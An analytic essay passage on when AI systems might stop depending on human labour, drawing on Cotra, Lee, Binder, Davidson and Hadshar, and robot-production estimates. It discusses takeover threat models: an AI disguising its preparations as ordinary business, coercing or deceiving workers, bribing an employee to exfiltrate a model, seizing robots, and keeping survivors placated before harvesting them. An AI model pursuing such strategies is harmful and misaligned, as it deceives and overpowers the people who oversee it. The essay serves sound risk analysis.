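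New chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Miners dig up very pure quartz, manufacturers turn it into silicon wafers, and factories called fabs etch circuits into the wafers. Only a few companies, spread around the world, can do each step, and much of their knowledge is held only by engineers who learned it on the job.

An AI Impacts post concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would also be killing itself. Even an AI that thought it could learn all the jobs that keep it running would be risking its future unless it practised them first, and people would notice an AI running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying. The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, because an AI without them might not mind dying. One commenter objected that the post overstates the obstacles because it doesn't look for ways round them,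 as an AI would. For example, a superintelligence could stockpile chips or run fewer copies of itself. That would let it last longer without humans, but it would still need a new supply of chips eventually.

### Cotra's definition and forecast

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a test for when this dependence ends. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, robots, factories and power stations it already had. This is roughly the point at which Butler's machines would have "reproductive organs".

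In the post, first published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that to avoid shutting down, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintained and eventually replaced the power supply and the buildings. At first they could multiply by making their software more efficient, fitting more copies on the same chips. After that they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. They would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short and protect themselves against dangers such as solar storms.

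The test covers what people have built as well as what AI systems can do. If AI systems were clever enough to run a power station, but people still did all the repairs by hand, the systems might not be able to build robots fast enough after the last person died. Cotra expects AI systems to take over such work soon after they are able to do it, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate their own work, and regulation, habit and physical obstacles would delay them by no more than a couple of years.

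In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten. These are her personal judgements, not derived from a model. She also thinks AI systems might take over the world while they still depend on people for important physical tasks, and then become self-sufficient with the help of people they have tricked or forced.

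### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated this forecast later that year in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, for the magazine Asterisk. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

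Lee bases this on years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not common. He thinks robots that match the human body are much further off than delivery robots were. Once someone has a working prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to put 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired robots to work.

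Cotra thinks robots do so little useful work today mainly because the software that controls them is poor. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the machines themselves are inadequate, in which case the hardware would have to improve too.

Dancing is easier for a robot than picking up an object without crushing it, because a grip requires the right force. A human hand has many touch sensors, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that nobody yet has the equipment to record the signals a robot would need to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars add radar to their cameras.

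There is good evidence that a clumsy hand under skilled control can do a lot. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that people who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers, and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Many people with hooks still have one good hand, so their work overstates what a hook can do alone. But Lee accepts part of the point and thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

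Robot hands are also improving. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes a new hand that can sense touch over its whole surface. Its maker, AgiLink, says it has produced more than 15,000 dexterous hands. These are the company's own claims, and they don't show whether the hands could do a mechanic's job.

**Wear and repair.** A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. The $30,000 robot in the earlier example costs about 82 cents an hour if it lasts five years, but almost $17 an hour if it lasts only 90 days, far more than a person whose upkeep is $2 an hour.

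Reliability is still a serious problem for the companies that make these robots. In October 2026 Tesla reported that it had begun producing its Optimus robot on a factory line, according to the Argentine news report *Del prototipo a la fábrica* in La Opinión. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said reliability remained a central obstacle, and this year's robots will stay inside the company for testing. The same report describes a more encouraging case at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a robot made by the American firm Figure AI worked for eleven months and took part in more than 30,000 production cycles.

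**Unwritten knowledge.** Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the fabs running again, because thousands of workers in Taiwan have unwritten knowledge, such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra argues that AI systems might cope better, because companies have a commercial reason to train AI on this knowledge before anyone vanishes, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

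Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that companies already buy video from people who wear a camera while they work, because robots cannot learn hand movements from the internet. The same method could work for the physical skills needed to run a chip factory, although they are very different from washing dishes.

Lee's example tests whether AI could survive sudden human extinction, which is harder than replacing people gradually. A superintelligence that kept the engineers alive could watch them, question them and practise while they could still correct its mistakes.

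### How many robots there are

Robot production is growing fast, though from a very low level. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in their Epoch AI report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn that this rate is easier to sustain at a few thousand robots than at a million.

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in 2026 differ. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that another research firm counted 19,100 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the Chinese technology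 site ITHome (2026).

Most of these robots do little that would help keep an AI running. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids from the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13 per cent went to factories and 5 per cent to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that greeted or guided visitors in places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

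Forecasts for 2030 vary widely. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects more than 510,000 humanoids to ship annually by then. Another firm, Omdia, thinks shipments of advanced robots could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Musk hopes that Tesla alone will make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027.

Denain and Rivière ask how fast humanoid robot production could grow if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Gearboxes would also run short. Each humanoid needs about six of one precision type, and the world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030 manufacturers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million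 humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

If factories made 2 million humanoids in 2030 and output doubled every year, they would have made 100 million by the end of 2035, which fits Cotra's forecast better than Lee's. But this assumes the breakthrough that Lee doubts, and reaching 100 million working robots would take longer if many wore out. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, but a superintelligence might expand production faster.

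### People with cameras and earpieces

Before robots can do everything, AI systems could direct people. Cotra and Lee both imagine workers who wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do all human work at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might do almost everything while a few thousand people handled the remaining tasks. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people, because jobs like climbing telegraph poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables are scattered around the world. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, it needs a person at that mine, even if machines do 99 per cent of the digging.

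Part of the disagreement is about how large the AI economy would be. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If the number is 30 million and machines take over 99.9 per cent of the work, 30,000 people could do the rest. If the system then grows a thousandfold, it would need 30 million people again. An AI that aimed only to survive could therefore manage with far fewer people than one that aimed to expand quickly.

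A crude market for such work already exists. In early 2026 a software engineer, Alexander Liteplo, launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can hire people for physical jobs. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a gimmick, and reports that one agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Other jobs included collecting parcels and reviewing restaurants. Most people who signed up asked for $25 to $70 an hour.

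Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* notes that some jobs on RentAHuman drew several applicants but were never completed, and that people often seemed to be setting up the tasks themselves. The site is therefore weak evidence that AI systems already need humans for physical work, but better evidence that people would offer to do it. Soon after the site launched, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported about 81,000 registered workers and 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand people for each agent. By late 2026 the site claimed more than 787,000 profiles.

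### From directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe AI systems directing human workers as the first of three stages in a much larger change. In the second stage, robot factories build more robot factories without human labour. In the third, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms (nanotechnology). Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note.

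They estimate that directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Each worker becomes more productive | about 2 times |
| Firms organise work better | about 3 times |
| People who lose office jobs take up manual work | about 2 times |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. They base the gain per worker on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the gain per firm on evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the average. These gains may overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they have better workers. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Tenfold therefore looks more like an upper estimate for this stage than a central one.

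Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast robot factories could multiply. The simpler one compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and machinery, so it would take about two years to produce its own worth. This ignores human labour, which is half the cost of production, but automated factories could also run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make growth another two to four times faster, which brings the doubling time to about a year or less.

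Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But rapid growth would require new factories, which cost more to build in a hurry, and this raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management lowers it again to about a year.

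Both methods depend heavily on the adjustments. The same note also says initial doubling times are likely to be "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure in August 2026 with much more detailed data. He used American government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others. This method was invented by Leontief, who feared that machines would replace workers as they had replaced horses. People now consume about four-fifths of output, but an economy that could build its own workers could put nearly all of its output into more mines, power stations and factories. Binder calculates that such an economy would double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

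Growth would start more slowly, because today's factories make mostly consumer goods and very few robots. Binder expects total output to take several years to double after AGI arrives, by which he means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the meantime, factories might employ more people than before.

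The two estimates aren't fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for drawing their attention to the method of comparing output with capital, and both estimates rely on American data about how fast industry can reproduce its own equipment. Both also assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so they can't settle the argument between Cotra and Lee.

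Binder answers Lee's point that people would have to do the last 1 per cent of many jobs. He says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could do more of it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That argument holds if workers can move to wherever the remaining tasks are and are able to do them, perhaps with an AI guiding them through an earpiece.

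Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, expects superintelligent systems to build a robot economy within months of starting, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him. He imagines converting all the world's car factories to robot production. Denain and Rivière found that refitting a single American car plant takes six to ten months when it goes well. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore requires a superintelligence to beat the best human projects at thousands of sites and suppliers simultaneously.

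### Breeding is slow and coercion is quick

These forecasts leave little time to change humans as farmers have changed chickens.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| First doubling of total output after AGI (Binder) | several years |
| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | more likely than not by 2036 |
| Raising a child to working age | about 18 years |
| Self-sufficient AI (Lee) | median around 2076 |
| Six human generations, at 25 years each | about 150 years |

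Belyaev's foxes took six generations to produce pups that whimpered for human attention. Even on Lee's median forecast, AI systems would stop needing people after two human generations. Breeding people for docility would make sense only if AI systems took centuries to become self-sufficient or never did, or if the superintelligence wanted people for something other than keeping itself running. Genetic engineering could make larger changes in one generation, but the AI systems would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

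Coercion works much faster than domestication. Governments at war have conscripted millions of people within a year or two, using ordinary police and paper records. A superintelligence that controlled food, money and communications might need less time. It could use the people alive today and get obedience through threats, rewards or surveillance.

Keeping people for a short time could also make their treatment worse. A farmer looks after breeding animals because she will want their young later. A superintelligence that expected to need human workers for ten years would get no useful work from a baby born today, so under the upkeep condition it would have no reason to feed one, except perhaps to keep the parents working. It would have just as little reason to prevent injuries that appear only after twenty years, or to train a worker for a job that robots would soon take over.

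### What leverage people would have

People can refuse to do work that an AI depends on. Binder argues that governments became answerable to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil revenue can ignore their people, and often do. He fears that full automation would put every government in that position.

An AI that depended on tens of millions of people in many countries would have to keep most of them cooperative. AI Impacts argues that an AI could try to enslave or persuade skilled workers, but that winning over everyone in a worldwide supply chain is much harder than winning over a small group it has chosen. Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people the AI supply chain requires and track that number over time. She warns that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could manage with a few willing helpers or people it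 had coerced.

The number of people AI systems need could become small quite early. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, not counting those who make the parts. A few tens of thousands of workers could do enormous damage by stopping work, but an AI could afford to pay that many people very well or to guard all of them.

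Taking direction from AI systems would weaken workers' position further, because people who only follow instructions are easy to replace. The queue of workers on RentAHuman suggests that replacements would not be hard to find.

A strike would also hurt the strikers. People depend on the same power grid as the data centres, and they go hungry within days if food deliveries stop, whereas a chip can sit unused for months. A superintelligence with its own generators and spare parts could hold out longer than the strikers.

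People would therefore have the most leverage early, while AI systems still needed humans with many different skills and had few robots. People could use that leverage to seek promises about what would happen later. But an AI that didn't care about people would keep its promises only while it had a lot to lose by breaking them, and it would have less to lose as it replaced people. To get lasting protection, people would have to use their leverage to keep control of the chips, robots and weapons.

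Humans might not see in advance when AI systems will stop needing them. AI Impacts expects an AI's preparations for independence to be conspicuous, because it would have to practise making chips and running a power grid. But if Cotra is right about commercial incentives, companies will automate chip factories and power stations anyway to make money, and an AI's preparations could look exactly like ordinary business. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are still essential.

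### What happens to people an AI no longer needs

Most people would stop being useful to AI systems long before the last worker did. If AI systems needed 30 million workers, that would be fewer than one in 250 people alive today. Some of the others would grow the workers' food or look after their children, but billions would do nothing the AI systems needed.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI researcher Andrew Critch of Berkeley and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto describe how AI systems could stop needing humans. In one scenario, AI systems can already do all essential economic work, but society doesn't allow the most capable ones to act in public without human consent. So these systems run companies from closed facilities and send instructions to human employees. The employees find this demoralising, since many realise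 that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it.

A social media AI then bribes and frightens an employee of an AI company into handing over a copy of a more capable system. The two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of people side with them, and together they win a global war. To avoid further conflict, the AI systems make life pleasant and entertaining for the survivors, many of whom fall in love with AI companions. Meanwhile, the systems secretly build a robot economy that can run without people. Once it is ready, they harvest living things, including people, for fuel and building material.

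The survivors cannot infer from their comfort that they are safe. The AI systems treat them well to avoid unrest, and stop doing so once unrest no longer matters. The scenario also fits Cotra's view that AI systems might take control first and become independent of humans later.

Another of their scenarios requires no intent to kill. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest but no longer have the economic or political power to stop it, and most starve.

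Critch and Tsimerman present these stories as possibilities to avoid and give no probabilities. The robot economy scenario is least convincing at the end, where the systems go straight from not needing people to harvesting them. A human body contains little material that an advanced industry couldn't get more easily elsewhere. The land and energy people use are worth more, so the farmland story is the more plausible of the two. An AI could also leave people alone until it had a use for their land.

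### Uses that might outlast self-sufficiency

An AI could still find people useful after it stopped needing them. A later post in Planned Obsolescence names three milestones for any industry. At adequacy, machines can barely produce something without people. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow the industry more than removing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, because dealing with and feeding them takes more than they contribute.

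Self-sufficient AI requires only adequacy in the industries that produce AI. If its factories could run without people at 30 per cent of their usual output, the AI would survive human extinction but lose 70 per cent of its production, so it would have a strong reason to keep its workers. People would stop meeting the upkeep condition only around supremacy, and the time until then would depend on how fast robots improved. For AI research, Cotra expects only about three years between adequacy and supremacy. She thinks physical production would come later and depend on how quickly AI systems could build and install enough machines.

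She argues that at supremacy in AI production, people would be worse than useless for almost any goal that an outsider could check by looking at the physical world, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. That would rule out keeping people for manual work. It would also remove most of the case for keeping them as insurance against breakdowns, unless a fault could disable every machine and leave people unharmed.

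The remaining uses are those that require a human. Binder says people may want other people to keep jobs such as babysitting and singing, but these jobs depend on human customers with money to spend. The employees in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario are useful because society requires a human go-between, and that use would end when the AI could ignore that requirement. Research on human minds or bodies might last longer, but it would require only a small fraction of the people now alive.
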